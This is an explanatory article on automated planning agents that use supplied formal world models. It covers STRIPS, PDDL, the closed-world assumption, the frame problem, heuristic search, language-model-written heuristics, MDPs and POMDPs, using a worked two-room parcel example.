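# Planning agents with a supplied formal world model: how they work, and whether they can represent anything outside it

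## What is a formal world model, and what does it mean to plan in one?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of how a world works, a starting state and a goal. It returns a list of actions that leads from the start to the goal, or reports that it found none. Typical uses are logistics, robot tasks and telescope scheduling.

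A *formal world model* is a mathematical description of how the world works. It specifies the possible states, the actions and what each action does, precisely enough for a program to compute with. A *supplied model* is one that designers write and give to the agent, which never changes it. A *learned model* is inferred from data, either by the agent or during the agent's training.

A planner with a supplied model computes every step from what its designers wrote. This seems to imply that it has no beliefs about reality beyond the model, and that even a very capable agent of this kind would act only on the world its designers had described. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what these models contain and on the conventions that fill their gaps. So do the questions of whether anyone could build a capable agent that stays inside a supplied model, and who could write a model good enough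 to make the agent useful.

### States, fluents and actions

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969). McCarthy and Hayes defined a *situation* as the complete state of the universe at an instant. They acknowledged that nobody will ever describe a situation completely and that we can only give facts about it. To express these facts, they introduced the *fluent*, a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, "It is raining at place x" is a fluent that is true in some situations and false in others.

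McCarthy and Hayes also needed a way to describe what actions do, so they wrote *result(p, σ, s)* for the situation that follows when person p carries out strategy σ in situation s. They held that *result* exists "only in certain representations of the world", because an action that nobody is going to take has no single definite outcome in the world. For example, someone asked how he would feel tonight if he had challenged a man to a duel may reply that it depends on what could have made him do such a thing.

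Classical planning, the simplest and oldest kind, works entirely within such a representation. The designers choose a finite set of fluents, each true or false, and a *state* is the set of fluents that are true. The universe has dropped out of the definition. What remains is a planning problem, which textbooks usually write as a tuple of four items:

P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩

F is the set of fluents and A is the set of actions. I is the initial state, a subset of F. The *goal* G is also a subset of F, and any state that contains all of G counts as success. Each action a in A consists of three sets of fluents. Its *preconditions*, pre(a), must hold before the agent can take it. Taking the action makes its *add effects*, add(a), true and its *delete effects*, del(a), false.

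An action is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s. Taking it leads to the state

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is a copy of the old one with the action's deleted fluents removed and then its added fluents inserted. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that starts from I and ends in a state containing G, with each action applicable in the state produced by the actions before it. This definition assumes that the initial state is fully known, each action has exactly one outcome, and only the agent changes anything. Planners for games of chance or for robots with poor sensors have to relax these assumptions.

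F and A make up the formal world model. I and G define one task in it, and a designer can pose many tasks in the same model.

### Two rooms and two parcels

A robot with one gripper stands in room A. Two parcels, p1 and p2, lie in room B, and both must end up in room A. Nine fluents are enough:

- robot-at(A), robot-at(B)
- at(p1, A), at(p1, B), at(p2, A), at(p2, B)
- holding(p1), holding(p2)
- free (the gripper is empty)

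There are three kinds of action, where p stands for either parcel and r for either room.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(r, r′), with r and r′ different | robot-at(r) | robot-at(r′) | robot-at(r) |
| pick(p, r) | robot-at(r), at(p, r), free | holding(p) | at(p, r), free |
| drop(p, r) | robot-at(r), holding(p) | at(p, r), free | holding(p) |

Filling in the rooms and parcels gives ten concrete actions: two moves, four picks and four drops. The initial state is {robot-at(A), at(p1, B), at(p2, B), free} and the goal is {at(p1, A), at(p2, A)}.

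Nine true-or-false fluents allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but only 16 are reachable from the start. The robot can be in either of two rooms. Each parcel can be in A, in B or in the gripper, which gives nine arrangements, but the gripper can hold only one parcel, so eight are possible. Two robot positions times eight parcel arrangements makes 16. The other 496 combinations include ones where the robot is in both rooms at once or the gripper is free while holding p1. The model has no rule against these, but the actions never lead to them from a sensible start. If a designer mistakenly wrote an initial state with the robot in both rooms, the planner would still plan from it.

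The shortest plan has eight steps:

| Step | Action | Fluents true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | move(A, B) | robot-at(B), at(p1, B), at(p2, B), free |
| 2 | pick(p1, B) | robot-at(B), holding(p1), at(p2, B) |
| 3 | move(B, A) | robot-at(A), holding(p1), at(p2, B) |
| 4 | drop(p1, A) | robot-at(A), at(p1, A), at(p2, B), free |
| 5 | move(A, B) | robot-at(B), at(p1, A), at(p2, B), free |
| 6 | pick(p2, B) | robot-at(B), at(p1, A), holding(p2) |
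| 7 | move(B, A) | robot-at(A), at(p1, A), holding(p2) |
| 8 | drop(p2, A) | robot-at(A), at(p1, A), at(p2, A), free |

No shorter plan works. The robot has to pick up and put down each parcel, which takes four actions. It can carry only one parcel at a time, so it has to cross from B to A twice, and because it starts in A, it also has to cross from A to B twice. Fetching p2 first gives a second plan of the same length. With only 16 states, a person can find a shortest plan on paper. Real problems have far too many states for that, so planners need clever search methods.

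In the table's model, a parcel has no room while the robot holds it, because pick deletes at(p1, B) and no new location is added until drop. The parcel has no location to update during a move, so move doesn't need to have any effect on parcels. Another model of the same robot could keep a location for the held parcel, but move would then have to change it.

### Where STRIPS and PDDL came from

The add and delete lists come from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the program in *STRIPS* while they were still implementing it, and Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it at a conference in London in a paper also titled *STRIPS*. The institute used the program in its research with Shakey, a wheeled robot that drove between rooms and pushed boxes.

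The original STRIPS program used richer states than the sets above. It represented the world as a collection of formulas in first-order logic and used a theorem prover called QA3 to work out whether a precondition or goal followed from them. The name STRIPS now usually refers to the simpler language of preconditions, adds and deletes, without the theorem prover.

In 1998, a committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for a planning competition, so that researchers could run different planners on the same problems. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes a language meant to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts exist, which actions are possible and what the actions do. The language deliberately leaves out advice on which action to try for which goal. The International Planning Competition's *PDDL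 papers* lists several later versions, each with new features. But most planners support only the STRIPS part of the language or a small extension of it, according to the Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

In PDDL the pick action looks like this:

```
(:action pick
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (at ?p ?r) (free))
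  :effect (and (holding ?p)
               (not (at ?p ?r))
               (not (free))))
```

Symbols with a question mark are variables, and the planner substitutes actual parcels and rooms for them. A designer writes *not* in front of an effect to make the fluent false, since PDDL has no separate delete list.

### The closed-world assumption

The initial state of the parcel problem lists four of the nine fluents. The other five are false because PDDL, like most planning languages, applies the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything the description does not state as true counts as false. The designer does not have to write that p1 is not in room A or that the gripper is not holding p2.

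This saves a lot of writing, but it means that a state cannot mark a fact as unknown. Suppose the designer forgets to list *free*. A person reading the description would probably assume that the gripper is empty, or ask. In the model, the gripper is not free, even though it holds neither parcel. No pick action is applicable, so the robot can only drive between the rooms, and a correct planner will report that the task is impossible.

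Ghallab and colleagues included a flag, *open-world*, that lets a designer switch off the closed-world assumption for a domain. The original STRIPS did not rely on the assumption in this form. In Nilsson and Fikes's worked example, an object C stands at place c, and part of the goal is that C should *not* be there. STRIPS could not conclude that C was not at c just because no statement placed it there. Nilsson and Fikes had to add a general formula, that an object in one place is not in a different place, so that the theorem prover could derive "C is not at c" from "C is at b". Under the closed-world assumption, a planner just checks whether the fluent "C is at c" is in the set.

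The assumption makes unlisted *fluents* false, but it doesn't apply to facts that have no fluent. The statement "p1 is red" is neither true nor false in the parcel model, because F contains no fluents about colour. The same is true of statements about a third room or a person standing in the doorway.

### The frame problem

A second convention deals with change. When the robot moves from A to B, its location changes and the parcels in B stay put. This has to be written down, even though it seems obvious. McCarthy and Hayes discovered this when they tried to prove, in logic, that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up his number and dialling it. The proof failed because it did not follow from their premises that the caller still had a telephone after consulting the telephone book.

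They could repair it by adding that looking up a number does not move the telephone, but then every action needs such a statement for nearly every fluent. McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that n actions and m fluents may require mn of these statements, which logicians call *frame axioms*. The *frame problem* is how to describe what actions do without listing everything they leave unchanged.

Even the parcel example needs many such statements. Its ten actions and nine fluents make 90 pairs. Each move changes two fluents and each pick or drop changes three, which gives 28 changes and leaves 62 pairs in which nothing happens. For a robot with a hundred parcels and ten rooms, there are over 2.3 million pairs, of which 6,180 are changes. Variables make the written list much shorter, since one formula can cover all parcels and rooms, but the planner still has to apply the formulas. An earlier planner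 by Cordell Green relied on such formulas, and Nilsson and Fikes objected that after each step the system might have to prove again that some box had not moved.

Their own answer was the rule that an operator's description names only the relations the operator affects, and the program assumes that all the others stay valid. In the formula for γ above, this is the part that copies the old state. McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested something similar, attaching fluents to a "frame" and presuming each one unchanged unless the action's description lists it. Nilsson and Fikes went further and applied actions outside logic. The theorem prover answered questions within a single world model, and a separate mechanism produced the next one. So the persistence of the parcels in room B follows from a convention about how to read the lists, not from a proof in STRIPS.

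Under this rule, whoever writes the lists must include every change an action causes. Ghallab and colleagues illustrated PDDL with a puzzle by the planning researcher Edwin Pednault, in which someone has a dictionary at home and a briefcase with a paycheck inside. The briefcase and the dictionary must get to the office, and the paycheck must stay at home. Moving the briefcase also moves whatever is in it, so the designers had to write a conditional effect covering every object inside. Without that effect, the briefcase in the model would arrive at the office while its contents stayed at home.

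The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". Besides the STRIPS rule, logicians have developed formalisms in which "things stay as they are" is a default that later information can override. But philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, took the name for the wider puzzle of how a machine with an enormous stock of facts could determine which of them to reconsider after each action. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is, and if a spoon was resting in the cup, it has to update the spoon's location too.

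This wider puzzle hardly arises for a planner with a supplied model, because the designers have already listed what each action changes. I would not call that a solution, and presumably Fodor would not either. It moves the judgment of relevance from the machine to the people who choose the fluents. Fodor gave an example of how much depends on that choice. Call every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle. The idea that most actions leave most things unchanged therefore holds only for a suitable vocabulary, which the planner does not choose.

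### Soundness and completeness

Researchers judge planners mainly by whether they are sound and complete. A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns reaches the goal in the model. It is *complete* if it returns a plan whenever the model contains one. A planner that returns the eight steps above has answered correctly, which anyone can confirm by applying γ eight times. A planner that returns no plan for the parcel problem is incomplete.

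Both properties relate a program to a model, not to an actual building with parcels in it, which is why people can prove them as theorems. The solution checker that came with the first release of PDDL likewise took only a sequence of actions and the problem definition as input, with no data from a camera or other sensor. Ghallab and colleagues counted a sequence as a solution if it was feasible from the initial situation and the goal was true at the end.

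If someone has bolted p2 to the floor of room B, the robot will fail at step 6, but the plan is still a solution to P and the planner that produced it is still sound. If the designers forgot to include the drop action in the model, no reachable state contains at(p1, A), and a complete planner will correctly report that there is no plan, even though the robot could open its gripper.

Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an *operator*, which turns one world model into another during planning, from the *routine* that the robot runs to push a box. They considered giving STRIPS "fictitious" operators with no routine behind them, so that it could assume a subproblem had some solution and leave the details until the robot got there. In the model, a plan containing such a step is as good as any other. Ordinary operators do have routines, but a proof of soundness does not show that a routine does what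 its operator describes, so somebody has to check separately that the robot's pushing routine has the effects that the model gives for *push*.

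## How does a planner find a plan?

The simplest method is *breadth-first search*, which applies every applicable action to the initial state and stores the resulting states. It then does the same to each of those states, and so on outwards, skipping any state it has already stored. In the parcel problem, it works through all 14 states fewer than eight actions from the start before it reaches the goal. The method is sound and complete, and the first plan it finds is a shortest one.

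It fails on larger problems because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts. With n parcels, the robot from the example can reach (n + 2) · 2ⁿ states. That is 16 states for two parcels, about 23 million for twenty, and about 46 trillion for forty. At a million states a second, searching the forty-parcel problem would take almost a year and a half. Yet a person can describe the plan at once: drive over, pick one up, drive back, put it down, and do this forty times.

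Other problems have no such shortcut. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that, once all the variables in a STRIPS problem have been filled in, deciding whether it has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even writing a plan down can take exponential time, because some plans are exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs, for example, needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

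Simplifying the actions doesn't help much. *Complexity Results for Planning* (Bylander, 1991) had already shown that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when each action has only two preconditions and two effects. These results concern the worst case. They mean that no planner can be fast on every problem, assuming the usual conjectures, but one could still be fast on many of the problems people actually pose.

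### Best-first search

Most planners search the same states as breadth-first search but in a better order. They use a *heuristic*, a function h that takes a state and estimates the remaining cost to the goal. In the parcel problem every action costs 1, so the cost is just the number of actions. Write g(s) for the cost of the cheapest path to state s that the search has found so far. The planner keeps a queue of states and gives each a priority f(s):

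1. Put the initial state in the queue.
2. Take out the state with the lowest f. If it contains the goal, return the actions that led to it.
3. Otherwise *expand* the state: apply every applicable action, compute f for each resulting state and add the new ones to the queue. If an action leads to a known state by a cheaper path, record that path.
4. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, report that there is no plan.

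*A\**, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, uses f = g + h, an estimate of the total cost of a plan through s. *Greedy best-first search* uses f = h and ignores the cost already incurred. It often reaches a goal sooner, but the plan may be longer than necessary. *Weighted A\** is a compromise between the two, with f = g + W · h for some W above 1.

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the true remaining cost. With an admissible heuristic, A\* returns a lowest-cost plan. Suppose A\* removes a goal state with cost C from the queue. Any lower-cost plan would have to pass through a state still in the queue. Because h doesn't overestimate the remaining cost, that state's f would be below C, so A\* would have removed it first. If h can overestimate, this argument fails, because one estimate that is too high may leave the lowest-cost path in the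 queue behind a worse one.

### Estimates from a world where nothing becomes false

A planner that accepts any model must derive its heuristic from the model. *Planning as heuristic search* (Bonet and Geffner, 2001) does this by ignoring all the delete lists, a simplification now called the *delete relaxation*. In the relaxed problem, actions add facts but never remove them. After move(A, B) the robot is in both rooms, and after pick(p1, B) the parcel is both in room B and in the gripper, which is still free.

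Without deletes, five actions solve the parcel problem:

move(A, B), pick(p1, B), pick(p2, B), drop(p1, A), drop(p2, A)

The robot never has to drive back, because it still counts as being in A after driving to B. No shorter relaxed plan exists, since each parcel needs a pick and a drop and the robot has to get to B. The heuristic h⁺ is the length of the shortest relaxed plan, so h⁺ = 5 at the start, while the shortest real plan has 8 actions. h⁺ is admissible because any real plan also works in the relaxed problem. Preconditions only require facts to be true, so extra facts cannot block an action. The shortest relaxed plan can therefore never be longer than the shortest real one.

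Unfortunately, computing h⁺ is NP-hard, and the planner needs an estimate for every state it reaches. Bonet and Geffner therefore estimated the cost of each fluent separately. The cost c(p) of a fluent p in state s is

- 0 if p is already true in s
- otherwise, the minimum of 1 + c(pre(a)) over all actions a that add p

What remains is how to combine the costs of several preconditions or goals. Taking the largest gives the heuristic h-max, and adding them up gives h-add. From the start of the parcel problem the costs are:

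| Fluent | Cheapest action | Cost with h-max | Cost with h-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot-at(B) | move(A, B) | 1 | 1 |
| holding(p1) | pick(p1, B) | 2 | 2 |
| at(p1, A) | drop(p1, A) | 3 | 3 |
| holding(p2) | pick(p2, B) | 2 | 2 |
| at(p2, A) | drop(p2, A) | 3 | 3 |
| Both goals together | | **3** | **6** |

h-max looks only at the most expensive goal and is admissible, since achieving two facts can't cost less than achieving one of them. h-add treats the goals as independent, so here it counts the drive to room B twice. It is closer to the truth because the real robot does have to make that drive twice. But h-add is not admissible. Suppose there are three parcels and the robot has a cart that holds any number of them. The real plan takes eight actions (two moves, three picks, three drops), and h-add gives nine.

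The three heuristics change as follows along the eight-step plan:

| Actions taken | True remaining cost | h-max | h⁺ | h-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A\* with h⁺ expands 11 states if it breaks ties in favour of the lower h. Eight are on the plan, and the other three belong to the mirror-image plan that fetches p2 first. A\* must expand those three because their f is 6 or 7, below the plan's length of 8. Greedy search with h-add expands only the eight states on the plan. It finds a shortest plan here, but isn't guaranteed to.

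A better estimate helps much more on some problems than on others. Betz and Helmert (2009), in *Planning with h+ in Theory and Practice*, wrote special code to compute h⁺ in several domains and ran A\* with it. A *domain* is a set of fluents and actions shared by many tasks, such as stacking blocks. On one task with nine blocks and a true cost of 30, h⁺ was 16 at the start and h-max was 9. A\* expanded 13,215 states with h⁺ and about 3.8 million with h-max. Another domain, Gripper, is similar to the parcel problem, but its robot has two grippers and moves balls. On the largest Gripper task, the true cost was 47, h⁺ was 33 and h-max was only 2, yet A\* expanded about ten million states with either. The balls are interchangeable, so the search probably works through nearly every combination of balls the robot could already have moved.

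A more accurate heuristic also has to save more search time than it takes to compute. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, ran greedy search with many standard heuristics on 720 tasks, with 30 minutes for each. The search solved 352 tasks with h-add, 214 with h⁺, 153 with h-max, and 116 with a blind heuristic that only recognises goal states. It solved 350 with the FF heuristic, which quickly constructs a relaxed plan that need not be the shortest. So when any plan will do, a fast estimate that sometimes overshoots can be much more useful than an exact relaxed cost.

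### Graphplan

Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst's Graphplan (1995) instead builds alternating layers of facts and actions. The first layer contains the facts of the initial state. The second contains every action whose preconditions appear in the first, plus a "do nothing" action for each fact that carries the fact forward. The add effects of all these actions make up the next layer of facts, and so on.

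Graphplan also records pairs of actions or facts that cannot occur together, called *mutexes* (short for mutual exclusions). Without mutexes, the layers would reproduce h-max, and both goals of the parcel problem would appear in layer 3. Two actions are mutex if one deletes something that the other needs or adds, or if a precondition of one was mutex with a precondition of the other in the previous layer. Two facts are mutex if every way of producing both uses mutex actions.

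After one step, robot-at(A) and robot-at(B) both appear, but they are mutex because the only action that produces robot-at(B) deletes robot-at(A). After two steps, holding(p1) appears, but it is mutex with robot-at(A) because the robot can't pick up a parcel in B and be in A at the same time. Graphplan therefore cannot use drop(p1, A) yet. Each goal first appears in layer 4, and the two goals remain mutex until layer 7.

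Graphplan looks for a plan only then, working backwards from the goals. It picks actions that achieve the goals and are not mutex with each other, makes their preconditions the new goals one layer earlier, and continues until it reaches the initial state or has to backtrack. For the parcels, this search fails at layer 7. Mutexes only rule out pairs of facts, but the obstacle here is a combination of three. The robot needs seven steps, one too many, to be in A and holding p2 with p1 already delivered. Graphplan adds another layer, searches again and finds the eight-step plan. Bonet and Geffner pointed out that the layers amount to a refined version of h-max, which raises the lower bound for this problem from 3 to 7.

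### Planning as satisfiability

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman turned planning into a logic puzzle. Fix a number of steps T, and create one true-or-false variable for each fluent at each time and one for each action at each step. A formula then states that

- the initial facts hold at time 0 and the goal holds at time T
- an action requires its preconditions before it and brings about its effects after it
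- a fluent changes only if an action that changes it took place
- at most one action happens at each step

The third condition deals with the frame problem, and a program can generate it from the add and delete lists. For example, if p1 is in room A at time 4 and was not there at time 3, then drop(p1, A) was the fourth action.

For the parcel problem with T = 8, the formula has 161 variables: nine fluents at nine times and ten actions at eight steps. The planner passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If there are none, the planner increases T and tries again. The formulas for one to seven steps have no solution, but the formula for eight steps has two, one for each order of fetching the parcels. In each solution, the true action variables show which action to take at each step.

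If a problem has no plan, the planner could keep lengthening the formula forever. In principle it can stop, because a shortest plan never visits a state twice and so has at most 511 steps with nine fluents. But that bound roughly doubles with each added fluent, so it is too high to be useful for large problems.

### Which planners people use

In 1998, three of the four planners in the STRIPS track of the first International Planning Competition used ideas from Graphplan or satisfiability. The fourth, Bonet and Geffner's HSP, used the h-add heuristic. It solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round, and none of the others solved more than 64, though HSP often took longer or returned longer plans. Heuristic search then became the dominant approach. *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works* (Hoffmann, 2005) calls heuristics based on the delete relaxation the key technique behind the progress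 between 1998 and 2004.

Fast Downward, which Malte Helmert introduced in 2004, is now the common base for planning research. It first rewrites true-or-false fluents as variables with several values. In the parcel problem, p1 gets one variable with the values A, B and gripper, and p2 gets another like it. Adding one variable for the robot's location and one for whether the gripper is free gives 36 combinations instead of 512. LAMA, from 2008, builds on Fast Downward and combines the FF heuristic with *landmarks*, facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as holding(p1) in the parcel problem. Scorpion, another extension of Fast Downward, finds optimal plans.

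*International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports on three tracks. The optimal track requires the best possible plan, the satisficing track rewards better plans without requiring the best, and the agile track rewards finding any plan quickly. According to *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026), LAMA, by then 15 years old, came fourth of 22 in the satisficing track and outperformed every entrant in the agile track, including the winner, DecStar. The International Planning Competition (2026) scheduled numeric tracks, in which models include quantities such as fuel, with results due in June or July.

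LAMA's showing made Lequen and colleagues wonder whether the field had made any conceptual progress. They repaired the code of 29 planners from past competitions and ran them all on the same computers, with tasks from 42 domains. Some of the totals were:

| Planner | Competition year | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | 37 |
| BlackBox 2 (Graphplan and satisfiability) | 1998 | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
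| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, new version | 2011 | 781 |
| Madagascar (satisfiability) | 2014 | 380 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

No planner beat FF until LAMA, and since then every competition has produced a new leader. The gains have been modest, about 22% from LAMA's 2011 version to Levitron, and uneven across domains. System R, a planner from 2000 written in Prolog, solved all 30 tasks in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20.

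### Heuristics written by language models

The heuristics so far work for any model, but an expert can often write a better one for a single domain. In the parcel example, when the robot is in room A with an empty gripper, the shortest remaining plan has exactly four actions for each parcel still in B. An expert used to have to write such a heuristic for each domain, but since 2025 researchers have had language models write them.

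Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave a language model the PDDL description of a domain, two training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains and some of the planner's code. They asked it for a heuristic in Python, sent the same prompt 25 times, and kept the function that solved the most training tasks. The planner then used this function on every new task in the domain, without further calls to the language model.

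The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks compared with at most 29. In Pyperplan, a slow planner written for teaching, greedy search solved 373 of 720 tasks across eight domains with functions written by DeepSeek R1, and 243 with the FF heuristic. The best standard heuristic in Fast Downward, which is written in much faster C++, solved 324. Generating the 25 candidate functions cost about 77 US cents per domain. Much of the gain came from two domains, including Spanner, where a worker walking down a one-way corridor must pick up enough single-use spanners to tighten the nuts at the end. R1's function solved 70 of the 90 Spanner tasks, while the standard heuristics each solved 30. But in Floortile it solved only four tasks, fewer than FF.

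Language models can also write whole plans themselves, an approach tested in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). Any mistake they make then goes straight into the plan. A mistake in a heuristic does less harm, because the function takes a state and returns a number that the planner uses only to order its queue. The planner's own code still checks the preconditions and computes the next state from the add and delete lists, so a poor function may waste hours or lead to a needlessly long plan, but it can't put a parcel in room A or let the robot pick up something that isn't there. Likewise, the delete relaxation can put the robot in two rooms at once, but the planner uses that impossible state only to produce an estimate, so it never becomes part of a plan.

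A smaller version of R1 generated candidate functions, 64.5% of which crashed on every training task. The ones that Corrêa and colleagues selected solved 214 test tasks, fewer than FF did.

Completeness does depend on the heuristic, because planners usually discard states with an infinite estimate. A function that wrongly returns infinity may make the planner miss a plan and report that there is none. The argument also assumes that the code only returns a number, but a Python function running inside a planner could in principle alter the planner's data. This is a good reason to run a separate plan checker on the result.

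Later work reduced the computation needed to find good functions. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) aimed for heuristics that are good enough for hill climbing, which always moves to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. Even h⁺ isn't good enough for the parcels, since it is 5 before and after the first move. Whenever a candidate got stuck on a training task, a program sent the language model that state and the estimates around it, with a prompt to repair the heuristic. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 3.4 candidates on average instead of 25. Evaluating them took 10.75 minutes per domain, compared with 206 CPU-hours for the earlier method. The program stopped checking a task after 30 seconds and counted it as passed, so a heuristic that passes may still get stuck. Others have extended the idea to new kinds of models. *Successor-Generator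 Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) covers numeric problems written in the programming language Rust, and *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) covers planning that breaks tasks into subtasks.

Gestrin and Seipp had language models write heuristics that work in any domain. Their system repeatedly prompted a model to modify existing C++ heuristics and kept the ones that performed well on training tasks. The planner solved 368 of the 720 test tasks with the best new heuristic, a variant of FF, and 352 with h-add. Gestrin and Seipp chose which heuristics to highlight by their test results, so some of this 16-task lead may be luck.

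None of these functions is admissible by design, so A\* could return plans that cost more than necessary when using them. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the language model choose which facts to keep in a simplified problem. Exact costs in the simplified problem never exceed the real ones. Keeping only the robot and p1 gives a cost of 4. Keeping only the robot and p2 adds 2, with moves treated as free because the first problem already counted them. The sum is 6, which is better than h⁺ and still admissible. The method matched or beat the best standard alternative in four of seven domains.

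In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could write any function as long as it also proved the function admissible in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof must show that the estimate is zero at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. If every action costs 1, the estimate falls by at most 1 per action and reaches zero at the end of any plan, so it can't have started above the plan's length. For a lift that carries passengers, the function adds two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board and one for each floor the lift still has to visit.

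Each domain took about 70 minutes and cost US$17.30 on average. LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion. Most of the difference comes from the Spanner domain, without which the totals are 209 and 191. On 270 tasks from three unpublished domains, which could not have been in the language model's training data, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 67 and Scorpion for 51.

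These proofs are about the PDDL model, and Pereira and colleagues note that an inaccurate model can still lead to unsafe plans in the real system. They found an inaccurate model through LeanPlan, which checks its proof's assumptions before each search. One check failed on a Floortile training task from the 2023 competition. The task's initial state listed a tile as clear while a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could drive onto the same tile.

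## How does a planner deal with chance, hidden facts and opponents?

The assumptions of classical planning often fail. Grippers slip, parcels turn up in the wrong room, and a chess player faces an opponent. Designers need richer models to handle these cases, and the planner often has to return more than a plain list of actions.

### Markov decision processes

Suppose the robot's gripper sometimes slips, so that each pick succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. The eight-step parcel plan now works only if both picks succeed, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the first pick fails, the robot drives back to room A with nothing to drop. Adding a spare pick to the plan doesn't help, because pick requires an empty gripper and so can't be applied if the previous pick succeeded. The robot needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. A policy that picks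 up p1 whenever the robot is next to it with an empty gripper will try again after a failure.

The standard model for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, define it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩:

- S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
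- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A classical action is the special case in which one next state has probability 1. In a supplied MDP, the designers write the 0.8 into the model just as they write the add and delete lists.

The *value* V\*(s) of a state is the highest total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

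V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + β · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V\*(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Textbooks usually write γ, but here γ already stands for the transition function of classical planning.) In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. An agent that knows V\* can act optimally by looking one step ahead and choosing the action that gives the maximum.

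The parcel problem has costs instead of rewards, so the planner minimises. Every action costs 1, there is no discounting, and goal states have value 0:

V\*(s) = minₐ [ 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V\*(s′) ]

If no action can fail, V\* is exactly the true remaining cost that heuristics such as h⁺ estimate. With the slipping gripper, let x be the expected number of attempts needed to pick up a parcel. The robot makes one attempt, and with probability 0.2 it is back where it was:

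x = 1 + 0.2x, so x = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25

The whole task takes four moves, two drops and two successful picks:

4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1.25 = 8.5

The expected cost therefore rises from 8 to 8.5. Chance can also change which action is best. Suppose the robot has a slower grip that costs 2 and never fails. The ordinary grip has a lower expected cost, 1.25, but if its success rate drops below 0.5, its expected cost exceeds 2 and the optimal policy uses the slower grip.

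### Value iteration

The Bellman equation defines the value of each state in terms of the values of other states, which are also unknown at the start. *Value iteration* solves this by guessing and correcting:

1. Set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every state that isn't a goal, compute the right-hand side of the equation from the current values. The results are the new values.
3. Repeat step 2 until the values hardly change.

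Each pass through the states is called a sweep. After k sweeps, V(s) is the lowest expected cost of acting from s for at most k steps. In the parcel problem, the value of the initial state rises by 1 in each of the first eight sweeps, because the robot can't finish in fewer than eight steps. It then rises to 8.36, 8.46 and 8.49, approaching 8.5. With a discount factor below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most that factor, so the values always converge.

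This is easy with 16 states, but chess has about 10⁴⁷, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). At a billion states a second, a single sweep through them would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years, so planners for large problems have to focus on the states they could soon reach from the current one.

### Hidden facts

An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) drops this assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and a function Z(a, s′, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965, and operations researchers developed it further. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) applied it to planning in artificial intelligence.

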